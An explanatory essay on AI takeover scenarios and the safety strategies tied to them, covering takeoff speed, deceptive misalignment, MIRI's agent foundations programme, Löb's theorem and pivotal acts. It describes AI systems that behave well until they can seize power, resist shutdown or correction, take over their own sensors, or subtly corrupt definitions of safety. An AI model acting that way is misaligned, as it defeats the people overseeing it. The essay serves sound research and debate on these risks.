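# AI safety strategies and the takeover scenarios they assume

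## The two scenario packages and the strategies attached to them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. Nobody has seen one happen, so work on preventing it starts from imagined scenarios, which describe how quickly AI becomes dangerous, how many systems take part, and what goes wrong with their goals. AI safety researchers have proposed strategies ranging from pure mathematics to international treaties, and most of these were developed alongside a particular scenario. People who reject the scenario tend to reject the strategy too, which may be a mistake if the strategy doesn't depend on the parts of the scenario they doubt.

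### Three variables

By 2021 there were enough published takeover stories that it was hard to tell how they differed. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, 2021) compared seven of them and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

One difference between the scenarios is speed. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within days to months, much faster than past progress suggests. In a slow takeoff, AI improves continuously, and intermediate systems change the world before superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at essentially every task) arrives. A slow takeoff could still be quick by ordinary standards.

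The scenarios also differ in how many actors end up with power. In a unipolar outcome one AI system or project dominates, while in a multipolar outcome many share power. The usual route to a unipolar outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough that its holder could dominate everyone else.

Clarke and Martin distinguish two types of misalignment, outer and inner. A system is outer misaligned if it faithfully learned the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective fails to capture what they want. It is inner misaligned if it learned a different objective from the one it was trained on. Their example of inner misalignment is human evolution, which selected people for genetic fitness but produced people who care about many other things.

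Most arguments about strategy depend on a slightly different distinction, between proxy failure and deceptive misalignment. In proxy failure, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and the gap between the two grows harmful. In deceptive misalignment, an AI with unwanted goals behaves well while it is weak or being watched so that it can act on those goals later. Proxy failure is typically outer misalignment, and deception is easiest to picture as inner misalignment, but neither pairing always holds. A system that has faithfully learned to "maximise production" is outer misaligned, and it has every reason to behave well until its makers can no longer switch it off. A system that picks up a wrong goal in training is inner misaligned, but it could pursue that goal openly from the first day.

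The terms "inner" and "outer" describe where a bad goal came from, while "proxy failure" and "deception" describe how the failure appears. How it appears determines whether people can catch it by testing, which is usually what matters when judging a strategy. Clarke and Martin themselves doubt that the inner/outer difference has much practical effect in the fastest scenarios, since a system able to seize a decisive strategic advantage would seek influence either way.

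### Two stories and their remedies

A scenario package is a set of assumptions about speed, number of actors and type of misalignment that people usually make together. The two main packages each have a standard story.

The story for the fast package goes by the name "brain in a box". A single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. During training it acquired some arbitrary goal, and it performed well on the tasks its makers set because performing well was a good way to gain influence. By the time anyone notices a problem, it has improved so far beyond its makers that they cannot take back control. Competition between companies may explain why somebody built the system carelessly, but the takeover itself doesn't depend on it. The package is fast, unipolar and deceptive, and its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about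 existential risk from AI. (There is also a version in which the system faithfully pursues a badly chosen objective. Clarke and Martin suspect that most people who find the story plausible worry more about the arbitrary goal.)

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described this picture as a stereotype and thought failure would probably look different. In part 1, many AI systems gradually become more capable, and society gives them increasingly important work, including policing, logistics and running companies. Developers train them on things that can be measured, such as reported crimes, reported life satisfaction or wealth on paper. The systems get very good at improving those numbers, but the numbers reflect actual crime, wellbeing and people's control over resources less and less.

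This package is slow, multipolar and driven by proxy failure. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Christiano explained that he assumes no change in how strong competition is. Instead, goals that are easy to measure become easier to pursue, so the organisations that pursue them outcompete the rest. Competition still has to be strong enough to explain why people keep deploying the systems after some people have pointed out the danger. There is no single moment at which the process becomes irreversible, and Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems leave some humans alone, though mostly powerless, at maybe 50:50.

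The two packages suggest different strategies. If the first dangerous system allows no second try, the hard thinking has to come beforehand. This is the argument for agent foundations, mathematical research into what reasoning, goals and agency are, meant to be done before aligned AI is built. The same reasoning supports a pivotal act, a single action, usually done with an early powerful AI, that stops anyone from later building a catastrophic one. If trouble instead builds up over years, people can learn from it. Iterative alignment means finding and fixing failures in current systems and applying the lessons to the next ones. Warning shots, which are limited, visible failures that alert people before a catastrophe, help with this. Institutional reform tries to keep laws, firms and public bodies under human control as AI takes over more of their work.

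Three more strategies fit the two packages less neatly. A national project to build superintelligence before rivals do relies on the fast package's assumption of a decisive strategic advantage, but it also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Advocates of an international halt often argue from the fast package, though whether they have to is disputed. The third strategy sets out different plans for different lead times, where lead time is how long the front-runner could slow down for safety work before a rival catches up.

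### What researchers thought in 2020 and 2021

Researchers never agreed on which scenario was most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 people working on AI safety and governance in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

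In the breakdown posted under Clarke and Martin's article, the mean answers for the three best-known scenarios were 16% for a single hostile superintelligence, 16% for part 2 of Christiano's essay and 18% for part 1. War and deliberate misuse together averaged 26%, and "other" averaged 25%. These figures assume that a catastrophe happens, so they don't measure how likely one is. They also predate ChatGPT and are best read as a record of past opinion.

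Respondents disagreed a good deal, even though the averages were nearly equal. For every scenario at least one respondent answered 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave some scenario 5% or less. Still, the typical researcher spread belief over several scenarios instead of being certain of one. Clarke and colleagues calculated that six equal camps, each certain of a different option, would produce a mean absolute deviation of about 28 percentage points, and the actual figures were between 9 and 18. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

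### How likely are the mixtures?

Each option in the survey was a complete scenario, so the results don't show how likely a mixed scenario is, where some assumptions come from one package and some from the other. We can estimate that roughly with simple arithmetic.

If each of the three variables has only two possible values (fast or slow, one or many, deception or proxy failure), there are eight combinations. If both values of each variable are equally likely and the variables are independent, each combination has a probability of 12.5%. The two full packages then have a combined probability of 25%, and the six mixed combinations have 75%.

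Mixed scenarios can remain likely even for someone who leans towards one package. Someone who is 80% confident in each of "slow", "many" and "proxy failure", and treats them as independent, should give the full slow package 0.8³, or about 51%, and the full fast package 0.2³, or under 1%. Mixed scenarios get the remaining 48%.

Of course the variables probably aren't independent, and positive correlation moves probability from the mixtures to the packages. How much it moves is easy to work out. In any mixed scenario exactly one variable is out of line with the other two, so among the three possible pairs of variables, two pairs mismatch. Adding up the chances of a mismatch over all three pairs therefore counts every mixed scenario twice:

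$$P(\text{mixed}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_{12} + m_{13} + m_{23})$$

where $m_{12}$ is the chance that variables 1 and 2 come from different packages, and so on. Independent coin flips make each $m$ equal to 1/2, which gives back the 75%. If any two variables match three times in four, mixed scenarios fall to 37.5% and the packages rise to 62.5%. If any two match nine times in ten, mixed scenarios still keep 15%.

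The survey allows a crude estimate of belief in mixtures, because one of its listed scenarios, part 2 of Christiano's essay, is a mixture. It has many systems and gradual progress, as in the slow package, but the systems seek influence and behave well only until they can take it. Respondents gave it 16 of the 50 points they assigned to takeover, about a third. This probably understates belief in mixtures, since it was the only mixture on the list and at least a few of the write-in answers under "other" were variations on the named stories.

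### Why the variables might move together

The best argument for a strong correlation is that one cause could settle all three variables. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues this way for the brain-in-a-box story in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a paradigm discontinuity, meaning that the first dangerous AI will be built on, or behave according to, principles that today's systems do not reveal. He takes the human brain as proof that a simpler and far more powerful learning algorithm exists but has not yet been found. Once such an algorithm does anything impressive, he guesses, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. On this view, takeoff is fast enough that the first system to reach superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage before the world has prepared, which would produce a single winner. He also expects the new kind of AI to be much more prone to scheming than language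 models are.

All three conclusions draw support from the new paradigm and would lose that support together if the paradigm never arrived. Byrnes does not argue in the essay for his premise that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see them as on a smooth path there. His argument therefore shows only that the variables are tightly linked within his worldview. Even there, one link is less secure. He thinks that training a new-paradigm system might take a single consumer graphics card, which would put it within reach of tens of thousands of actors. In that case, only the speed of the takeoff would keep many of them from developing such systems.

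Even without a new paradigm, there is some connection between takeoff speed and the number of winners. A comment under Clarke and Martin's article considers a case where AI accelerates research so much that a one-year lead equals a hundred years of progress at today's rate. Any project with a one-year lead might then be able to dominate. But if everything accelerates equally, including the rate at which rivals copy each other, a one-year lead becomes as hard to obtain as a hundred-year lead is now. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The article's seven stories include a fast takeoff with many systems and a slow one with a single winner, so at least some researchers consider these combinations worth describing.

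### Beliefs and policies still come bundled

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, sorts expert statements into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep its AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace and power of the technology, but expect humanity to lose control of it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order.

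A government's policy depends on which doctrine it believes: one that believes in dominance might take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, while one that believes in replacement would see those measures as needless provocation. Yet the dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly in one assumption, whether anyone can control a superintelligence. The extinction doctrine covers both a sudden hostile takeover by one system and a gradual handover to many, so it includes both packages above.

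The paper sorts published statements into groups but doesn't count how many experts fall into each, and Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge across the groups. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is a good example. Amadori and colleagues cite him on using an AI lead to press other countries into non-proliferation, list his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe (which includes intentional misuse), and treat one of his essays as embodying the replacement doctrine.

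### Required and accompanying assumptions

Bundling causes problems when people use scenarios to choose strategies. In 2023, Maxime Riché tried to set priorities using the percentages from the survey by Clarke and colleagues. He assigned each scenario to one field of work and concluded that work on cooperation would be half as valuable as work on the hard version of alignment. Clarke replied that fields and scenarios do not match one to one. Certain kinds of cooperation, for example, would probably make both misaligned AI and war less likely. He thought it more useful to compare specific plans.

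Evaluating a specific plan means separating the assumptions it requires from those that merely accompany it. A plan requires an assumption if negating that assumption, while holding the others fixed, makes the argument for the plan fail.

How often a strategy is worth having depends on how correlated the assumptions in its package are. If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, a strategy that requires all three has its requirements met in 12.5% of cases, compared with 25% for a strategy that requires two and 50% for a strategy that requires one. Correlation narrows the gap. If any two assumptions have a 75% chance of being both true or both false, the figures are about 31%, 37.5% and 50%.

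## Agent foundations research

Advocates of agent foundations research have given several quite different reasons for it, some of which don't involve takeoff speed. It looks like the strategy most dependent on the fast package because the usual argument for it is that there will be no second try after the first dangerous AI.

The programme began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set it out as six open problems about how to build an AI that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the AI helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

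### The six problems

The problem of realistic world-models is about what a learner should believe when it is part of the world it is learning about. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction handles an easier case, in which the learner is outside its environment, receives one bit at a time from it, and tries to predict the next. The learner treats every computable environment as a possible source of the bits and gives simpler ones more weight. But a real AI runs on hardware inside the world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein had no formal description of that set of worlds, or of what "simpler" means within it.

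Specifying an AI's goal is also difficult. Suppose someone wants an AI to make diamonds and defines a diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the AI's best model of physics is quantum-mechanical, the model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, so the AI needs a way to identify diamonds in it. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. The easy alternative is to reward the AI for what it observes, but a capable system might then do best by taking control of its own sensors.

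Decision theory is the problem of defining the best available action. One approach is to work out what would happen after each possible action and pick the one with the best result, but a deterministic program will only ever take one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened after the others. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and so favours defection, even though the copy is certain to make the same move. One could add a rule that identical copies move together, but it would need a definition of "identical", because the other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language or make the same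 choice only 98% of the time.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for someone who knows all the facts but hasn't yet worked out what follows from them, a problem called logical uncertainty. For example, if a complicated machine drops a ball into one of two chutes, a person could know exactly how the machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Any AI that reasons about a plan or a piece of software is in the same position. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made progress on this problem by publishing a formal method called logical induction. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, credit it with addressing several problems in epistemology and probability.

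Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of reasoning about something smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a smarter successor can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The designer has to trust the successor for more abstract reasons, and the problem is to work out which reasons are good enough.

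Soares and Fallenstein group these four problems under the name highly reliable agent designs. The remaining two are about error and about values.

Error-tolerant design assumes that programmers make mistakes. People correct an ordinary program by shutting it down and editing it. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it would achieve less of that goal after being changed. Penalising deception doesn't obviously help, since the AI would then have a reason to look for deceptive behaviour that the definition doesn't cover. The aim is a design in which the incentive to resist correction never arises. One small test case is to find preferences that make an AI switch off when someone presses a shutdown button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the pressing. Soares and Fallenstein knew of a partial solution but no complete one.

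Value specification is the problem of getting the right goals into the AI. Nobody can write out everything people care about, so the AI has to learn it from examples. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. The AI might then build many smiling mechanical dolls, which would be a simple case of proxy failure. Soares and Fallenstein want an AI that notices which questions its examples leave open and asks about them.

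### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

Vingean reflection shows what this research is like in practice, because a simple version of it runs into a theorem.

Suppose an AI reasons in a formal theory $T$, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, and takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The AI can't predict the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. Write $S_b$ for "$b$ is safe" and $\Box S_b$ for "$T$ proves $S_b$". To approve the successor, the AI needs to get from the existence of a proof to actual safety:

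$$\Box S_b \rightarrow S_b$$

According to Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only for statements $\varphi$ that it already proves. This limit holds even though the implication seems trivial, since it amounts to saying that what $T$ proves is true, and the AI already relies on $T$ for everything.

The proof is short if we assume Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. Since $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this strength can do that only if it is inconsistent. So the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and therefore $T$ proves $\varphi$.

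The AI can therefore establish the formula only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. If it could establish the formula for every action, $T$ would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The AI could check the successor's actions one at a time, but then it would have to do the successor's reasoning itself.

One workaround is to give the AI a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_1$ be $T$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T$ proves is true. An AI that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T$, but that successor can only approve one that uses a theory weaker than $T$. Repeating the construction $n$ times gives a theory $T_n$, and an AI that starts with $T_n$ reaches $T$ after $n$ generations of successors. A self-improving AI would therefore have to weaken its theory every time it became smarter, which is undesirable.

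Real AI systems don't decide what to do by formal proof, and Soares and Fallenstein didn't expect them to. They studied logic because people already use formal methods where they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software, and because many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at a probabilistic version. By 2014 there were partial solutions in toy models. Critics understandably doubted that any of this would matter to a neural network. The work's appeal is also understandable, because it took a theorem to show that the safe-sounding argument "My successor reasons the way I do, and I reason well" isn't safe.

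### Why do the theory first?

*MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Muehlhauser, 2015) explains that MIRI looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could leave to later AI systems. The last condition rules out problems like machine vision, which an AI would have a reason to improve whatever its goal is. An AI with the wrong goal, however, may have no reason to fix that goal.

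The argument for doing theory before building anything also relies on distrust of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator. The resulting circuit used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. A smarter system could find much stranger options, and its behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to them.

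Agent foundations researchers compare their work to Claude Shannon's on chess. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No machine can search the whole tree, but the description makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. More than a century earlier, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another.

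Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory, and they thought developers might even reach superintelligence with heuristics nobody understands. But they considered it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system. Their comparison with chess doesn't support that claim, because nobody ever had to align a chess program.

They didn't claim to know when the theory would be needed. Superintelligence was still "firmly in the domain of futurism", they wrote, and they expected a better understanding to help whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant but thought having no preparation was the bigger risk.

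### If machine learning scales

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps the beliefs behind disagreements over alignment. It gives two separate reasons for choosing foundational research, both under the question of whether current machine learning techniques will scale to general human-level AI. A researcher might doubt that they will and so not want to commit to studying them, or might think that alignment needs deep insight into intelligence whether or not the techniques scale.

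The argument from doubt about scaling assumes a paradigm discontinuity of the kind Byrnes expects. Safety work on current systems may not carry over to an AI from a new paradigm, but a general theory of agents might, if it covers algorithms nobody has invented yet. The argument from the need for insight does not assume a new paradigm, since someone can believe both that language models will become superintelligent and that nobody will understand why they do what they do.

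Evidence for scaling therefore weakens the doubt about scaling but doesn't affect whether alignment needs deep insight. Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that machine learning will scale, and thinks that if it does, there is a 40% chance that alignment will still need deep insight. At least one of the two reasons for foundational research applies in 50% + 0.5 × 40% = 70% of cases. If better models then raise confidence in scaling to 90%, the total falls to 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. Foundational research has lost most of the support it got from doubt about scaling, but it still has a rationale in nearly half of the cases.

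Even if deep insight is needed, it may not come from agent foundations research. If advanced AI turns out to be a very large neural network, the missing insight may be about what training does to neural networks, and theorems about idealised agents may not supply it. So evidence for scaling indirectly weakens the second reason, because it makes this research less likely to provide the insight, even though insight is no less necessary.

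### What the theory would have to deliver

Researchers who agree that alignment needs deep insight may expect very different things from agent foundations theory. Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for highly reliable agent designs and found that people on both sides of the debate often confused these arguments with one another.

The most modest argument for agent foundations research is that it is incidentally useful, which can be true even if it is no more important than other research. Wei Dai, for example, thinks work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail.

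The deconfusion argument is more ambitious. Its premise is that people are so confused about minds and agency that aligning an advanced AI is hopeless until they become less confused. MIRI compared the attempt to trying to fly to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Clearer concepts might be enough, even without a finished theory. Critics reply that people can also become less confused by studying machine learning. They also doubt that an imprecise theory can help with a real system, because too many uncertain steps separate the two.

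Two further arguments call for a precise theory, which Rice and Manheim define as one that still works with two or more levels of abstraction built on top of it. The precise specification argument is that such a theory would let people build an aligned agent from the ground up. The prediction argument is that it would let them predict roughly what any agent will do, even one that somebody trained by opaque methods. If $P(x)$ means that people can understand and predict AI system $x$ well enough, precise specification needs only

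$$\exists x\, P(x)$$

while prediction needs

$$\forall x\, P(x)$$

Rohin Shah, who co-created the 2019 map, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for either. Christiano also seems to doubt that a precise theory exists, since he suspects the details of good reasoning are messy.

The choice between these two goals matters more if machine learning scales. A recipe for building a different kind of agent from scratch helps only if somebody uses it in place of the methods that already work. A predictive theory would apply to whatever companies build, but it is much harder to find. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued that the research would produce a predictive theory, although John Wentworth, who also defends the approach, says he is working towards one.

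Rice and Manheim also list the conditions under which this research would deserve top priority: AI safety has to matter, safety work on machine learning has to be unlikely to succeed, and the theory has to help in at least one of the ways above. Takeoff speed isn't one of the conditions, and it could matter only by affecting the one about machine learning, for instance if a fast takeoff left no time to learn from experiments. An objection to all four arguments is that a better theory of reasoning might help people build more capable AI sooner. Dai has given this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

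### Dewey's objections

Daniel Dewey, whom Rice and Manheim cite among the critics, led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he published his reasons for doubting the approach, with numerical estimates. He agreed with much of MIRI's case, including that existing formal models of reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people might be unable to intervene after some point.

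He doubted that this research would help. He estimated a 20% or so chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming relatively little other alignment research had been done. He lowered that to around 10% after accounting for the other research, and thought the lower figure should guide decisions.

He was doubtful partly because he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, was very close to what MIRI wanted, but it didn't seem to have been applicable to any real system. Much of the credence he still had in the research came from the possibility that advanced AI won't look like today's, so evidence for scaling should have lowered it further.

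Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers for the organization, and they mostly saw little potential in them for reducing risk. Dewey knew of a counterexample to this kind of evidence, because he believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was an important advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it.

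Finally, he was about 75% confident that there was a better alternative, which was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If a lack of theory then caused problems, some would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers could turn to theory then. He made an exception for treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

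Soares replied that AIXI was a poor precedent because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also did not expect each theoretical problem to match one particular failure. He thought that understanding counterfactual reasoning, for example, should help people understand the first general AI systems better, which should make many different failures easier to deal with.

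He also corrected the impression that MIRI feared a single bug would end the world. He thought that if a safety-conscious project failed, it would most likely either fail to build general AI or build a system that was obviously misaligned and not know how to fix it. This matters for judging the strategy because such a failure would be neither sudden nor hidden.

Developers have since trained their systems on human text and human feedback, roughly as Dewey hoped. That makes his 10% estimate look too high, if anything. Even at 10%, he favoured funding some of this research, since few others would pay for it if Open Philanthropy didn't.

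### MIRI's change of strategy

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013. In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer effort had "largely failed". The agent foundations team kept working at MIRI for another three and a half years, though people sometimes take Soares's statement as a verdict on agent foundations.

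At the start of 2024, MIRI wrote in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its priorities, with the goal of an international halt. In June the agent foundations team left MIRI. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

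These statements are all about time. MIRI still held that people lack the understanding they need, and it wanted the halt to last until that had changed drastically. But it now thought there was less time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI researchers' median estimate was that general AI was nine years away. MIRI responded to the evidence for scaling much as the 2019 map would suggest. It stopped expecting current methods to fall short and still believed that alignment needs deep insight, but it no longer expected to get that insight in time.

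One commenter under the update disagreed, pointing out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Conceptual progress can also be sudden. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and then Einstein published special relativity. That's fair, but famous breakthroughs are a biased sample, because fields that stayed confused don't become famous examples.

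Another commenter, replying to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop research that the pause is supposed to make time for, when a halt would presumably make theory more valuable. MIRI had considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against it. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking only for themselves, still called the team a "slam dunk at the time".

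### Who does the work now

Research has continued outside MIRI in smaller pieces. The *Theory* page of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 65 papers under nine entries, including ten under agent foundations and four under tiling agents. Work on tiling agents studies how a self-modifying AI could stay aligned, and descends directly from the Löbian problem. Researchers under another entry are betting on a paradigm discontinuity. They expect that later AI might run on a very different substrate, perhaps one modelled on the brain, so they are looking for ways to infer an AI's goals that would work on any substrate.

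An organisation called Iliad runs most of the publicised meetings. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced its third agent foundations conference, for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Udell later announced a broader conference on the scientific foundations of alignment for that August, along with a taught course and a fellowship. The Dovetail fellowship also brings newcomers into the field. One of its fellows has been studying which kinds of agent must contain a model of the world.

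Researchers without an institution have a harder time getting funding. Abram Demski, who left MIRI in 2024 and works on tiling agents, set up a page for individual donations, partly to avoid repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. For comparison, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of research on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, and estimates that between 10 and 100 full-time staff work on it.

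### Does the bet need a fast takeoff?

If takeoff is slow, developers can study intermediate systems before anything irreversible happens. Cottier and Shah point out that anyone who hopes to use trial and error to make AI correctable assumes there will be many opportunities to try. A slow takeoff provides those opportunities, so it weakens the case for theory.

A slow takeoff doesn't remove the case for agent foundations research, because more opportunities to correct failures help only if the failures are visible and people know how to fix them. A deceptive AI could pass every test throughout a ten-year takeoff. Even without deception, a team could be in the position Soares described, able to see that its AI is misaligned but unable to work out how to fix it. Extra time for experiments might help that team, but only if it learns from them what it is missing. The strategy therefore assumes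 that people won't get the understanding they need just by fixing failures as they appear. A fast takeoff is one way for that to be true, but the strategy doesn't require one.

Agent foundations research doesn't assume a single winner. But the theory is harder to put into practice with many competing developers, since all the dangerous projects would have to adopt it, and Dewey worried that designs faithful to it might be too resource-intensive for any practical system. The research doesn't assume deception either, since value specification and ontology identification deal directly with proxy failure. They would help less with part 1 of Christiano's story, where competition keeps flawed systems in use after some people have noticed the flaws.

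The strategy requires dangerous AI to resemble a goal-directed agent closely enough for a theory of agents to describe it. If advanced AI is instead a large collection of specialised services, much of the theory does not apply. Developers also have to apply the results to real systems in time to prevent a takeover.

This last requirement leads to the opposite worry, that a fast takeoff leaves theory no time to mature. Theorists can use the time before takeoff begins as well as the time it lasts. I think the worry comes from confusing these two periods, or at least they are easy to confuse.

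Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 3% chance of maturing in any given year. If a sudden takeoff is ten years away, the chance that the theory is ready is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Stretching the takeoff over two years raises that only to 31%. If the sudden takeoff is forty years away, the chance is about 70%, so the start date matters far more than the speed in this example.

A slow takeoff could help much more if AI did the research. If AI systems made theoretical progress ten times faster during those two years, that period would be worth twenty ordinary years, and the 31% would become 60%. But Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems partly because they thought delegating them was unsafe. Their concern applies more to definitions than to formal proofs, which people can check without trusting whoever wrote them. It is much harder to check that a definition of "safe"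 or "corrigible" captures what people meant, and an AI with bad goals would have a strong reason to get it subtly wrong.

A fast takeoff therefore makes theory more necessary, and its main drawback for the strategy is that it eliminates a period in which AI might have helped produce that theory. The strategy looks best if takeoff is sudden but still decades away. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, theory is unlikely to succeed whether takeoff is fast or slow, unless AI systems can do much of the work or a halt in AI development provides more time.

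## Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is one proposed way to give alignment theorists more time, by preventing careless projects from building a catastrophic AI before the theorists finish. The best-known examples involve destroying other people's computers, which is a large part of why the idea is controversial.

### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of articles on AI alignment and mathematics. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for events that destroy the world, which made it awkward to refer only to the beneficial ones. The article warns against stretching the definition, since almost anything might have some tiny effect on the far future.

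Using an AI to copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed would count as a pivotal act. The researchers might still fail, but they would have about 27 years to think for every day that passed outside. Using an AI that could only report whether chosen theorems have proofs would not count. It might speed up mathematics, and that might help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many.

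Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red if good and black if bad. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

It is less clear whether a delay counts as a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that holds AI back by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay counts if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan is sure to work as long as humanity survives another six years. Without a second plan, the delay only postpones the catastrophe.

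In most of the debate, "pivotal act" has meant that one project forcibly shuts down all the others, and critics attack this version. The definition is broader and doesn't require force, secrecy or a single actor. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technology as a borderline case.

### The argument for acting alone

Yudkowsky made the case in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where it is spread over several entries in a long list of reasons for pessimism. Put in order, it has four premises:

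1. Soon after one project is able to build a catastrophic AI, several others will be able to as well.
2. At least one of them will build it carelessly.
3. Persuasion and law will be too slow to stop all of them.
4. The leading project can build an AI that is powerful enough to end the danger and reliable enough to be trusted with the task.

Therefore the leading project must use its AI to end the danger while it is still ahead.

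Yudkowsky suggested that two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. With twenty actors, it is 88%. He also argued that restraint among the biggest companies would only postpone the problem, because chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. Weaker and weaker actors will gain the ability to destroy the world unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely.

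Yudkowsky is least confident in the fourth premise. He doesn't think anyone is on course to build an AI that reliable, even though he would accept one that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Agent foundations research was one attempt to make this premise true.

### Why there may be no weak pivotal act

The fourth premise would be easier to satisfy if a modest act were enough to end the danger. An AI too weak to do serious harm could then perform it, and it wouldn't matter much whether that AI was aligned.

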